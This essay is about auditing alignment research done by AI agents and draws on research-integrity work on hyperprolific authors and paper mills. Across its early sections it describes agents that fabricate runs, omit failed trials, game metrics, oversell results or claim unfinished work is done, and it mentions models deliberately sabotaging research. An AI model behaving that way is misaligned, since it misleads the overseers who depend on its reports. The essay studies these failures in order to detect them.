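# Verifying and crediting alignment research when AI systems produce most of it

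## What automated alignment research is and what can go wrong with it

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to find out whether they do. For example, a project might train a chatbot to stop agreeing with users who are wrong, or build a test that shows whether a model states falsehoods under pressure. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but AI agents now do a growing part of it. These agents are language models that can run programs, search the web and act over many steps on their own. They propose methods, run experiments and write up results faster than people can check the work. Someone still has to tell the sound results from the unsound ones without reading them all, and decide who deserves credit for the work and who is responsible when it is wrong.

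### From alignment research to automated researchers

"Alignment" has several definitions, some of which conflict. A common one covers an AI system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists know little about what goals or values today's systems have, if any. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), much current research has the narrower aim of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

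The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) divides the field into forward alignment, which trains systems to be aligned, and backward alignment, which gathers evidence about whether they are aligned and governs them accordingly. This evidence can come from safety tests or from studying what goes on inside the model, for instance. A later test may catch a fault left in the model by a failed training method, but a faulty test can make a dangerous model look safe.

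An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human input. "Research agent" is the broader term for an AI agent that carries out and writes up research in any field. Jan Leike, who then co-led a team on the problem at OpenAI, described the plan in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He wanted to hand as many alignment tasks as possible to an automated system, then ask that system to work out how to align AI far more capable than people. By early 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was writing almost all the research code there and reading most of the transcripts. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) described a team of Claude agents that worked on an open research problem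 from first idea to final result.

The main reason to automate alignment research is to save time. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, worries that AI labour could speed up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on a small number of people, who work slowly. Carlsmith also argues that an AI able to do alignment research as well as top human experts is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, since anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the researcher.

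### How a run works

Set-ups differ, but the general course is much the same. Take sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A person chooses this failure, picks a model that suffers from it and settles on a metric. The metric usually comes from one or more benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, scored each benchmark by the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed:

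(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Suppose a model stays truthful under pressure in 40 of 100 cases before training and in 70 afterward. The method has closed (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or half, of the gap to 100%.

Then the agents take over, usually several at once. An agent reads earlier papers and whatever the other agents have posted, and picks a method to try, such as training the model on conversations in which it keeps a correct answer after the user objects. The agent writes the training program, runs it and submits the trained model to a separate program, which returns a score. The result goes onto a shared forum and a leaderboard, and the agent starts again. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each agent had to file a short paper without results before training, so that it could not later change its reasoning to fit the score. Training took about half an hour on one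 graphics processor, and a run could last two days.

People return at the end to look at the top of the leaderboard, read some of the write-ups and perhaps test the best method on data the agents never saw. They don't read most of the rest.

### More output than people can read

Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up 1,601 methods across all their runs. In smaller projects, a team of four to six agents can produce a couple of hundred submissions in 16 hours.

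Peer review times give a rough idea of how long reading all this would take. Reviewers surveyed for *Scientific sinkhole* reported spending about four hours on the first review of a paper. *A billion-dollar donation* uses six hours in its estimate of worldwide reviewing costs, based on a comparison of earlier surveys that ranged from five to eight and a half. At four hours each, the 1,601 write-ups would take one person about 6,400 hours, or three years of 40-hour weeks. At six hours each, they would take more than four and a half years. Two hundred submissions from a single 16-hour run would take 20 weeks at four hours each.

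These figures are rough and may be too high, because reviewers reported their own hours, people tend to overestimate how long they work, and an agent's write-up is shorter than most journal articles. But reviewing an agent's work could also take longer, because reviewers don't normally rerun experiments or go through code, and those may be the most important checks on an agent's work. Even at one hour each, reviewing the 1,601 methods would take 40 weeks of full-time work.

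Human review is also expensive compared with agent time. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent's model use cost roughly $4 an hour, excluding the processors used for training, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, a four-hour human review costs about as much as 150 hours of agent time.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike proposes letting the models try many things, filtering the findings and having the models repeat the most interesting ones many times. This seems right but incomplete, because the filter has to rank findings by something, and in most runs that is the score. A method with an inflated score is then more likely to reach a human reader than a sound method with a modest one.

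### Fabrication, shallow volume and metric gaming

The US government's rule on misconduct in health research supported by the Public Health Service defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them" (Federal Register, 2024). This is the current text, which covers allegations from January 2026 on. In a hypothetical case, an agent's training program crashes, and the agent reports that the method cut sycophancy by 12 points in three separate trials.

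Besides fabrication, the rule covers falsification and plagiarism. Falsification is distorting research that took place, by manipulating the materials or process or by changing or omitting results. For example, an agent falsifies its result if it runs five trials, drops the two bad ones and reports the average of the other three as the average of all five. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, results or words without giving credit, such as when an agent finds a method in a published paper, renames it and presents it as new.

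Officials wrote these definitions with people in mind. A finding of misconduct requires that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the Office of Research Integrity, the US agency in charge of such cases, excludes honest error. Whether an AI agent can intend anything is contested, but an auditor does not need to settle that, because reporting a trial that never happened misleads readers whether or not the agent meant to deceive them. For agents, fabrication therefore means reporting data, results or work that never existed, regardless of intent.

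Shallow volume means many outputs that add little knowledge because they repeat or barely vary earlier ones. For example, forty submissions might each have their own title and summary but use the same training method, differing only in how large a step the model takes at each update. Even if every number in them is correct, a reader who skims the list could conclude that forty methods support a finding when only one does. The US rule on research misconduct excludes self-plagiarism from its definition of plagiarism, so a researcher who keeps republishing the same idea commits no misconduct under it.

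Metric gaming means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Suppose a sycophancy test gives a point for every reply that disagrees with the user, and an agent trains a model to disagree with everybody. The score goes up and the agent reports it accurately, but the model now contradicts users who are right.

All of these faults can occur without any plan to deceive. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they plainly have not, mostly on larger or harder tasks. This is one practitioner's experience, not a measurement, but it fits the faults above well. A model with hidden aims could also sabotage the research deliberately, which is a separate danger that needs its own defences. *Automated Alignment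 Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets sabotage aside and argues that automated research could still mislead people badly about whether an AI system is safe.

### What research integrity can offer

Research integrity is the study and enforcement of honest and reliable practice in science. People in this field have dealt before with too much output and too little checking. *A billion-dollar donation* estimates that reviewers spent more than 130 million hours on nearly 22 million reviews in 2020. The field has also dealt with rewards that depend on counts. Universities have long hired and promoted people partly by how many papers they publish, which gives researchers a reason to split, pad or invent papers, much as a leaderboard gives an agent a reason to pursue a higher score.

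Investigators have responded by looking for patterns across many papers and asking for the records behind a claim. Under the US rule, if researchers claim to have the records of disputed work but refuse to hand them over, the refusal counts as evidence of misconduct. An auditor could treat an agent's missing log similarly.

The comparison has limits because many of the penalties in human science rely on the risk to a researcher's career, and an agent has no career. When an agent writes a bad report, the pressure to do so comes from its training, its instructions and the score it works for, all of which people can change directly. But it is also harder to tell whether an agent is trying to do good research. Carlsmith separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it, and observes that one often has good evidence that human colleagues are trying to do good research. Such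 evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so reviewers have to scrutinize the output itself more closely.

Many agents also share one set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Copies of the same model are therefore more likely to make the same mistake than separate human laboratories, whose staff have different habits and may catch each other's errors. Another copy may also approve the mistake on review. For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated in AI-produced research than in human research, and the volume of work to make the correlations harder to spot. Agreement among agents should therefore count as weaker evidence than agreement among independent laboratories.

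Agents are easier to audit than people in one respect, because software can record every step they take. Human researchers mostly publish what worked, but Wen and colleagues point out that an agent's log also keeps the failed ideas by default. An auditor can therefore count how many attempts came before the reported one, which is rarely possible with a human laboratory. However, the logs are long, and Chen and colleagues had a monitoring model read theirs in pieces because it could not process a whole log at once.

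### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some research is much easier to check than other research. Using a distinction from Leike, Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's findings imply, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down the rule they used. Bowkis and colleagues call other fuzzy tasks hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

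A lot of the work in alignment research relies on judgement. Researchers can test a model's mathematical ability directly, but they cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. Instead, they use behavioural tests, measurements of a model's internals and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much these reveal about how a powerful model would behave. Tasks that look well defined also require judgement. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, what scenario to build and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

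Leike calls automated alignment research "a hard fuzzy task" in *Alignment is not solved*, but is optimistic about it. Researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, and Leike expects people to understand the work of a human-level automated researcher because alignment is their own field. That is plausible for a single result, but it doesn't address the volume of work people would have to check. Carlsmith is most hopeful about empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science, and about work that people can check with formal methods. Conceptual research is harder, because people check it mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first and use it to improve ways to check the rest.

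Fabrication is mostly at the crisp end of this spectrum, since a program can often compare a reported number with the log of the run. Shallow volume takes more judgement to identify, because two methods can share nearly all their code and still differ in the one detail that matters. An auditor can check for metric gaming by testing a method on fresh data, which gives a clear answer, but whether the new test measures what people wanted from the model is again a fuzzy question.

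## What studies of hyperprolific authors say about volume

The quickest check on research output is to count it. An auditor can see that an agent filed 50 write-ups in a day before anyone reads them, but interpreting that number is harder. The best evidence on what it means comes from human researchers. Several teams have studied hyperprolific authors, whose names appear on an extremely large number of papers, to find out how they publish so much and whether their work suffers.

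### Who publishes a paper every five days

The best-known count of hyperprolific authors comes from Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack (2018), in *The scientists who publish a paper every five days*. They searched Scopus, a large database of publications, for anyone with more than 72 papers in any calendar year between 2000 and 2016. They tried to count only full papers (articles, conference papers, reviews and substantive comments), not editorials or letters.

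More than 9,000 people passed the threshold. About 86% of them published in physics, where a large experiment may list all of its thousand or more members on every paper, so the team excluded physicists. They also excluded 909 author records with Chinese or Korean names, because Scopus sometimes merged several people into one record. After they removed group names and errors, 265 authors remained. This is probably an undercount, because in 2016, when the records for Chinese names had improved, at least 12 authors based in China passed the threshold, more than in any other country.

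About half of the 265 hyperprolific authors worked in medicine and the life sciences, and many of those shared a project. Erasmus University Rotterdam had nine, more than any other institution, and seven of them wrote mostly about two long-running health studies of the local population. Another eleven, at different institutions, worked on one European study of cancer and nutrition. Cardiologists often published far more after they became heads of department. In these cases a high count may reflect a person's position or a team's habits more than their own work. Ioannidis later said that for much the same work, some teams list three authors and others list 500.

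Crystallography had a different pattern, with short author lists and very short papers. Three crystallographers had each published more than 600 articles in a single journal known for brief reports of crystal structures. These reports look much alike, but each can add a structure that nobody had recorded before.

Ioannidis and colleagues emailed all 265 authors to ask how they published so much. The 81 who replied mentioned hard work, large teams, many young researchers to supervise and, in some cases, very little sleep. In a separate survey, the team asked the authors who had passed the threshold in 2016 (coincidentally also 81 people) how often they met the usual authorship criteria in medicine, which require a person to contribute to the research, help write the paper, approve the final version and be accountable for it. Only 27 completed the survey. Of those, 19 said they had failed at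 least one criterion in more than a quarter of their papers, and 14 said they had failed the accountability criterion that often.

That admission is striking, but it comes from a third of one year's authors and concerns whose name belongs on a paper, not whether the paper is right. There is less evidence on errors. The record holder, with 2,566 papers since 1976, had retracted seven for repeating his own earlier work. The team searched the news for retractions by the next 20 authors on the list and found one, though a news search would miss many retractions and all undetected errors. The team wrote that they had "no evidence that these authors are doing anything inappropriate."

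### Newer counts

The number of hyperprolific authors has risen since. *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?* (Grove, 2026) reports that researchers at the American University of Beirut found 9,011 authors over the 72-paper threshold in at least one year from 2019 to 2024. Their count also excluded physicists.

The figure of 265 also leaves out the Chinese and Korean names, so the 34-fold difference between it and 9,011 overstates the group's growth. Before those names were removed, the 2018 study had roughly 1,300 author records outside physics, over 17 years. An increase from 1,300 in 17 years to 9,011 in six is still very large, although some of it could come from differences in how the two teams cleaned the data. The Beirut researchers also tried a lower threshold of 40 papers a year. The number of authors who reached it rose 66%, from 2,517 in 2019 to 4,189 in 2023,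 while the total number of publications rose 15%.

The thresholds of 72 and 40 are not standard. *The complex ecosystem of hyperprolific authors* (Antelmi and Pellegrino, 2026) reviewed 18 articles and found no agreed threshold or method. *Evolving patterns of extreme publishing behavior across science* used more than 60 papers a year, and other studies have used 36 or set a different threshold for each field.

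Some of the growth looks suspicious. Meho and Akl (2024), in *Using Bibliometrics to Detect Unconventional Authorship Practices*, examined universities whose output had risen sharply while their researchers appeared less often as first author or international collaboration jumped. They describe an engineering academic who averaged one article a year until 2021, then published 231 in 2022 and 516 in 2023, and was first author on three of those 747. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that in the published version of the study, which covered 14 universities, the number of authors with 40 or more articles a year rose from 23 in 2019 to 177 in 2023.

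Meho and Akl suspect that some of these authors received authorship as a gift or sold their names to universities that wanted to climb the rankings. But Meho and Akl chose the universities partly because first authorship had fallen there, so that fall can't also count as a finding. The rise in hyperprolific authors is better evidence because it was not a selection criterion, though it doesn't show what any one author did.

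A second check can make a publication count much more informative. *Gaming the Metrics?* (2025) recounted the articles of hyperprolific authors at Saveetha, an Indian institute, excluding those in journals that the databases had dropped. In the recount, none of these authors reached 40 articles in a year.

### Whether high output means worse work

*Hyperprolific authorship* (Abramo and D'Angelo, 2025) found that hyperprolific authors' papers had a higher impact, on average, than those of their peers. The study covered more than two million scholars from 2017 to 2019 and set a separate threshold for hyperprolific output in each field. Hyperprolific authors also tended to have large networks of co-authors. Abramo told Grove that they may also have more money and staff, and work in more visible fields.

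This is good evidence against treating a high count as a sign of poor work, but weaker evidence that the work is sound, because a paper's impact depends on how often other researchers cite it. At the universities that Meho and Akl suspected of questionable authorship, the share of articles among the world's most cited 10% grew by 12 percentage points. The academic with 516 articles in a year placed 80% of them in top-quartile journals. If people can buy or trade authorship of well-cited papers, the average impact of their work will look excellent. Abramo accepts that the high average doesn't rule out bad practice.

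A high count is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove misconduct. Clarivate, which publishes a yearly list of highly cited researchers, went further in November 2025 and excluded 432 authors because their publication rates were extreme for their fields. Abramo suggests that publishers instead ask such authors how their output fits with their contributions, their roles and the structure of their teams. This is fairer to the head of a large health study, who may have a good explanation. Counting papers also won't detect a researcher who fabricates one paper a year.

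Counts have to be used differently for AI agents. Nearly every agent would be hyperprolific by human standards, so the human threshold can't help an auditor choose between them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a team of five agents typically produced about 150 scored methods, or 30 per agent, in a run of up to two days. At that rate, an agent would pass the threshold of 72 in under five days.

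A more useful threshold is the most work the agent could have done in the time. Suppose an agent has one processor and each training run takes half an hour. It can complete at most 48 runs in a day. If it reports 60, at least 12 did not happen as described, and the auditor should ask for the logs. The excess shows only that something is wrong with the report, since the agent may have invented runs or cut them short without saying so.

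### Formulaic papers

The closest human case of shallow research produced in volume is a set of papers based on NHANES, a large US government health survey whose data are public. The survey covers diet, blood tests, illnesses and much else, so a researcher can pick one factor and one disease, test whether they are associated, and write up the result. Other researchers can then do the same with different pairs. In a 2025 study in *PLOS Biology*, Suchak and colleagues identified 341 papers of this kind. The papers came from many teams, so a check on hyperprolific authors could have missed most of them.

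Each of these papers might report its own calculation correctly, and the collection could still mislead. Suppose researchers can choose from 100 factors and 50 diseases, which gives 5,000 pairs, and none of the pairs has a real connection. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 250 pairs would still look connected by chance. If researchers write up only those, they will have about 250 publishable papers, all reporting connections that don't exist. A reader of any one paper can't tell how many other pairs researchers tested.

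In a comment under the Retraction Watch article, someone who claimed to be a student at one of the 14 universities described a machine learning version of the practice, in which students take a dataset and apply a model that nobody has yet applied to it. The commenter wrote that students could produce a new paper every day this way. The comment is anonymous and is not strong evidence of how common the practice is, but a research agent could follow the same method very easily.

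Papers that follow a template can have depth, as the crystal structures show. Each should be judged by whether it adds something that readers could not have got from the earlier ones. An auditor can estimate this for agents by measuring how much their outputs differ.

### Measuring how many ideas there are

One way is to sort the methods into families and see how evenly they spread. A family is a group of methods that rely on the same main idea, such as filtering the training data or combining several models. Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, turns the spread into a single number:

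H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of methods, or of agents, in family i, and the sum runs over every family with at least one member. The entropy H, in bits, is zero when everything belongs to one family and highest when all families have equal shares. Because bits are hard to picture, it helps to calculate 2^H, the effective number of families, which is the number of equally popular families that would have the same entropy.

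Take nine agents working at the same time. If each works on a different family, every share is 1/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If seven work on one family and the other two on one family each, the calculation is:

H = −(7/9) log₂(7/9) − 2 × (1/9) log₂(1/9) ≈ 0.28 + 0.70 ≈ 0.99 bits

That is about two effective directions, even though the agents cover three families.

| How nine agents divide | Entropy (bits) | Effective directions |
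|---|---|---|
| One on each of nine families | 3.17 | 9 |
| Three on each of three families | 1.58 | 3 |
| Seven, one and one | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| All nine on one family | 0 | 1 |

Both of the Anthropic studies of automated alignment researchers measured diversity this way. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families and tracked the entropy across the agents over time. Nine agents with no assigned direction quickly converged on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. Another nine, each given a different starting direction, stayed spread out, improved faster and ended with a higher score.

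Chen and colleagues also found strong convergence. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own answers with the sycophancy removed. If the remaining 2% all used one other technique, the entropy would be 0.14 bits, or 1.1 effective techniques. Of the methods for reducing power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues think the agents were following the dominant approach in the published literature. But on two of the ten alignment failures, the agents switched to preference optimisation once it began to score better.

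Chen and colleagues also tracked diversity over a run by dividing the entropy by its maximum for the number of families available, which was between seven and ten. This ratio, called evenness, stayed near 0.5 on average. Because entropy is logarithmic, an evenness of 0.5 means the agents were effectively using fewer than half the families. With eight families, for example, the maximum is 3 bits, so an evenness of 0.5 is 1.5 bits, or fewer than three effective families.

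### Whether breadth produces better results

The two studies disagree on whether diversity improves performance. Wen and colleagues' more diverse team did better, but they ran only one team in each condition, so luck could explain some of the difference. In Chen and colleagues' later study, scores kept rising while diversity stayed flat or fell slightly, and they concluded that breadth did not correlate with performance. Giving five agents different starting ideas from human researchers did not help either.

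Chen and colleagues also found that runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, and took this as a sign that the exploratory phase was the productive one. This is a weak argument for breadth because average diversity changed little during the runs, and most searches make their easiest gains first however they are organised.

They also tested novelty more directly by adding agents that could pursue a method only if a language model judged it new enough. The winning methods were more novel, and their scores matched or beat those from ordinary runs. In a separate behavioural audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

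Low diversity is not a fault in itself, so an auditor doesn't need to settle whether breadth helps. If a technique works, it may be sensible for every agent to refine it. But people can describe the result misleadingly. If 98% of 150 methods share one technique, calling the winner "the best of 150 methods" implies a wide search, when the work was closer to 150 attempts at tuning that technique. The result is then weak evidence about whether another approach would have worked better.

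Entropy also depends on who defines the families. Broad families hide real differences. When Chen and colleagues limited the sycophancy agents to plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score. When they also allowed a term that keeps the model close to a chosen teacher's answers, the best method closed 18.7%. A scheme that put both under "fine-tuning" would have missed the term that made the difference. Very narrow families can exaggerate diversity, because minor variants of one method could each count as a family. The auditor should therefore fix the families before looking at the outputs, and check some of the labels by hand if a model assigns them.

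Another simple check is when the useful results stopped. In a week-long run on a larger model, Chen and colleagues' agents found the winning method 80 hours before the end. The agents then made 112 more submissions, about half of the run's total, and none was better. A reviewer who wanted the best method could have skipped these, though they still had some value because a record of what failed can save others from trying it.

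### Limits on submissions

If there is too much to read, an obvious response is to limit how much each person can submit. For example, a preprint server could accept only two papers a month from each author.

The cap will probably have only a modest effect. It doesn't limit growth in the number of people who submit, and most researchers write fewer than 24 papers a year. It may not even stop hyperprolific authors. In the 2018 study, they were first author on only 7% of their papers, so a co-author could usually have submitted the paper instead. The cap also applies regardless of how careful a paper is, so a researcher with three good results in a month has to hold one back.

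Another approach is to target quality. In May 2026, arXiv, which hosts papers before peer review, announced year-long bans for researchers who submit careless AI-generated work (Cole, 2026). This targets the right people, but someone has to identify the careless work first. One critic in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that arXiv's staff could do so at scale.

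Limits can at least give a server time to decide on a policy. SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators while the server wrote a policy on AI, which it then released.

A limit per agent would be useless for alignment agents because the operator can start another copy. A limit per project makes more sense, and it should apply to the write-ups sent to human reviewers, not to the number of experiments, because limiting experiments would discourage agents from trying unpromising ideas. But if a project may send only ten write-ups and picks the ten with the highest scores, it may send ten versions of one method, and picking by score also favors inflated scores. A project could instead send at most two write-ups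 from each family of methods. In the example with seven agents on one family and one on each of two others, and one write-up per agent, reviewers would receive four write-ups instead of nine and still see all three families.

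## How paper mills are detected from patterns across many papers

Most work on detecting fabricated papers from shared patterns concerns paper mills, organisations that mass-produce low-quality or fabricated papers and sell them or places on their author lists. A fabricated paper can look ordinary when read alone, but when one organisation produces hundreds, they often share images, wording, journals or editors. Investigators can find these links without first proving that any single paper is false. Some of the same methods apply to an AI agent, because it also produces many outputs from one source.

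### How a paper mill works

A typical client of a paper mill is a doctoral student who can't graduate without a publication, or a hospital doctor who needs one for a promotion. The mill writes a manuscript, usually from a template and with copied or invented data, and sells the author positions. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* (Porter and McIntosh, 2024) points out that buyers don't know who their co-authors will be. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven such businesses and found a median price of $788 for the first author position on an article and $420 for the fifth.

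The mill then has to place the paper in a journal. Some mills send the same manuscript to several journals at once and wait for one to accept it. Others pay editors directly or use brokers, who arrange publication in journals where they have influence. According to GWU's *Paper Mills Are Bribing Journal Editors as Retractions Soar*, investigators who followed up one Chinese mill's advertisements found payments of up to $20,000 and a list of more than 50 editors who had signed on. In the extreme case, a mill takes over a whole journal and decides what it publishes.

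Some mills also sell peer reviews and citations (Byrne, Abalkina and colleagues, 2024, *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*). Nobody knows how large the business is. Byrne and colleagues cite estimates that mills produced between 2% and 46% of the manuscripts that journals received from 2019 to 2021.

Mills also try to avoid detection. One Russian business noticed that researchers were monitoring its site and added 17,763 fake contracts, with titles adapted from real articles. Richardson and colleagues could tell the fakes from the real contracts only because the fakes had a price of zero and a purchase button that didn't work. Mills may change a paper's text after they advertise it, so that a search for the advertised version finds nothing.

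### Editors with too many retractions

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025), looked for traces in the published papers themselves. It began with PLOS ONE, a very large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. The journal had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702 of them. Any editor may accept a few bad papers by accident, so the team had to work out how many were too many to be accidental.

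A simple count would be unfair, because the journal retracted a larger share of papers from some years than from others. The team therefore allowed for the rate in each year. If article i has a chance pᵢ of retraction, an editor who accepted n articles should expect this many retractions:

E = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The Poisson binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number of retractions when the chance of retraction differs from article to article. Suppose an editor accepted 60 papers in a year with a retraction rate of 0.1% and 40 in a year with a rate of 1%. The expected number of retractions is 0.46, and three or more would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

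That sounds suspicious, but at that rate about 183 of the journal's 18,329 editors would look this bad by chance alone. The team dealt with this by using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases. It ranks the m test results from the smallest probability to the largest and finds the last rank k at which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

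It then flags every editor up to that rank. If the test's assumptions hold, then on average no more than 5% of the flagged editors should be false alarms.

The procedure flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for comments on PubPeer, a website where readers mostly report problems with published papers. The team also looked for authors whose papers went to flagged editors unusually often. In all, it identified 45 editors, or 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles and 30.2% of those it retracted. Nearly 6% of the articles they accepted were later retracted, compared with under 0.2% for other editors. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted, and one group sent most of their own submissions to each other.

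This is strong evidence that something went wrong around these editors, but it doesn't show why. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Footprints of a fraudulent system* describes one editor who handled 79 papers, 52 of which the journal retracted. He said he had relied on the reviewers' reports and had no tools to detect conflicts of interest. Richardson has suggested that some editors may take bribes and others have informal arrangements with colleagues.

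The 30.2% figure may also exaggerate the difference between these editors and the rest. When a publisher finds one bad paper, it may recheck everything the same editor accepted but not what other editors accepted. The journal retracted more than half of the papers the closely linked group had accepted, with nearly identical notices, which suggests it investigated those papers together.

The team tried the same test on papers accepted within 30 days, since some investigators regard quick acceptance as a sign of a paper mill. The test flagged 88 editors but only seven authors who used those editors unusually often. PLOS ONE had once encouraged editors to work quickly, so speed was a poor sign of collusion there. The team had no usable list of editors for the conferences of IEEE, an engineering organisation, so it tested each conference as if it were an editor. At least seven conference series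 had an unusually high number of papers with suspicious wording every year they ran.

### Papers that share images

If two papers present the same image as the result of different experiments, at least one of those experiments did not take place as described. Richardson and colleagues used reports of such images on PubPeer to build a network in which each paper is a point and each shared image is a link. They kept only connected groups of 30 or more papers, sampled five links from each, and dropped any group in which a sampled link did not represent an image shared between papers. This left 2,213 papers and 4,188 links in 20 groups, the largest with 622 papers.

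A group of 622 papers is too large to be a single batch, so the team used a statistical method to divide the groups into more tightly linked clusters. It then used Shannon entropy to measure how each cluster's papers were spread across years and publishers. The two Anthropic studies used the same measure for the diversity of agents' methods. In nearly all clusters, the papers were far more concentrated by year and publisher than they would be in a random arrangement.

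The team thinks mills produce papers in batches from a fixed bank of images and place each batch through a cooperative journal. In *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (2025), Richardson contrasts this with publishers' usual explanation, that such papers slipped through the cracks. The batches fit that explanation badly, because papers that got through by luck should be more scattered. But some of the concentration could come from how people search. A reader who finds one copied image may look next at other papers from the same journal and year, and so report links that are close together.

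Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers in the network, so an auditor can't assume that a paper is sound just because no journal has retracted it.

### Moving between journals

Databases such as Scopus can deindex a journal, or stop listing it, if they lose confidence in its standards. This hurts a mill's business because many universities give credit only for papers in listed journals. Richardson and colleagues found that the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), a company based in India, adapted to deindexing. ARDA publishes a list of journals in which it can guarantee publication. It is a broker rather than a mill because it asks clients to supply their own manuscripts.

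The team used archived copies of ARDA's website to track its list of journals, which grew from 14 in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. In total, 188 different journals appeared on the list. Of the 39 Scopus-listed journals on it in 2020, Scopus later dropped 13, or 33.3%, compared with 0.5% of all the journals Scopus listed that year. In May 2021, ARDA removed a group of journals that Scopus had recently dropped and then replaced them with others.

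Many papers in these journals had nothing to do with the journal's subject. One, in a journal about HIV care, was about roasting hazelnuts. In the five journals that the team examined fully, the share of off-topic papers ranged from 34% to 98.7%. Checking for off-topic papers is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone having reported them.

### How fast suspected fraud is growing

Richardson and colleagues also combined experts' lists of suspected mill products into a collection of 32,786 papers. The yearly number of these papers doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers and every 15 years for all scientific papers. At those rates, over six years, suspected mill papers would increase 16-fold, retracted papers about 3.5-fold and all papers about 1.3-fold.

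The main limitation, which the team acknowledges, is that it could count only reported fraud. Experts believe most mill papers remain undetected, so the total is probably far too low. The growth rate could be wrong in either direction. If more people search for fraud each year, the count will rise even if fraud itself does not, and the team accepts that large-scale fraud may have existed long before anyone noticed it. There is also no standard definition of a paper mill.

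The study compared six closely related areas of RNA biology, using published corrections as a rough measure of how closely people reread the papers. Correction rates were similar in all six, at between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers, but the retraction rate was about 0.1% for research on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 and peaked at about 4% in two other areas. Different levels of scrutiny are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference in retraction rates, although people who hunt for fraud may choose different areas from people who correct honest mistakes.

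The same problem would affect an audit of AI agents. If an auditor checks one agent's work closely and another's hardly at all, the first agent will appear to make more mistakes. Mistake counts are comparable only if the auditor checks every agent's work at about the same rate and with the same care.

### Tortured phrases and other signs in the text

Mills and plagiarists also leave traces in their wording. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) describes papers that replaced standard scientific terms with strange synonyms. Artificial intelligence became "counterfeit consciousness", and a random forest, a common method in machine learning, became an "irregular timberland". Someone who works in a field would be unlikely to rename its basic concepts, so these phrases suggest that a program rewrote the text, perhaps to hide copying.

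The team found the first phrases by chance and used them to find others. It then searched the full text of published papers for 30 of the phrases. The journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matching papers, so the team examined it more closely. The median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. The team also found 40 overlapping sets of at least 20 papers with almost identical dates for submission, revision and acceptance. Individual papers contained references to articles that don't exist and stolen images. The odd phrases were most useful for leading the team to a journal with other problems.

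Cabanac and colleagues first suspected that tortured phrases came from language models or automatic translation. Cabanac now attributes them to "text spinners", simple websites that replace words with synonyms from a thesaurus. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* reports that he could reproduce the phrases with a spinner but not with large language models. His screening tool now contains more than 8,000 terms.

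This is a problem for the method because a fluent language model can reword a copied passage without producing anything strange. Investigators can look for words that models overuse instead, but writers adapt. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and several other words typical of ChatGPT became much less common in abstracts soon after people pointed them out in early 2024, while some less noticeable words, such as "significant", kept becoming more common. Porter and McIntosh expect text signals to fade and prefer to study who writes with whom. People who buy places on the same paper will rarely publish together again, and faking years of collaboration would be expensive for a mill.

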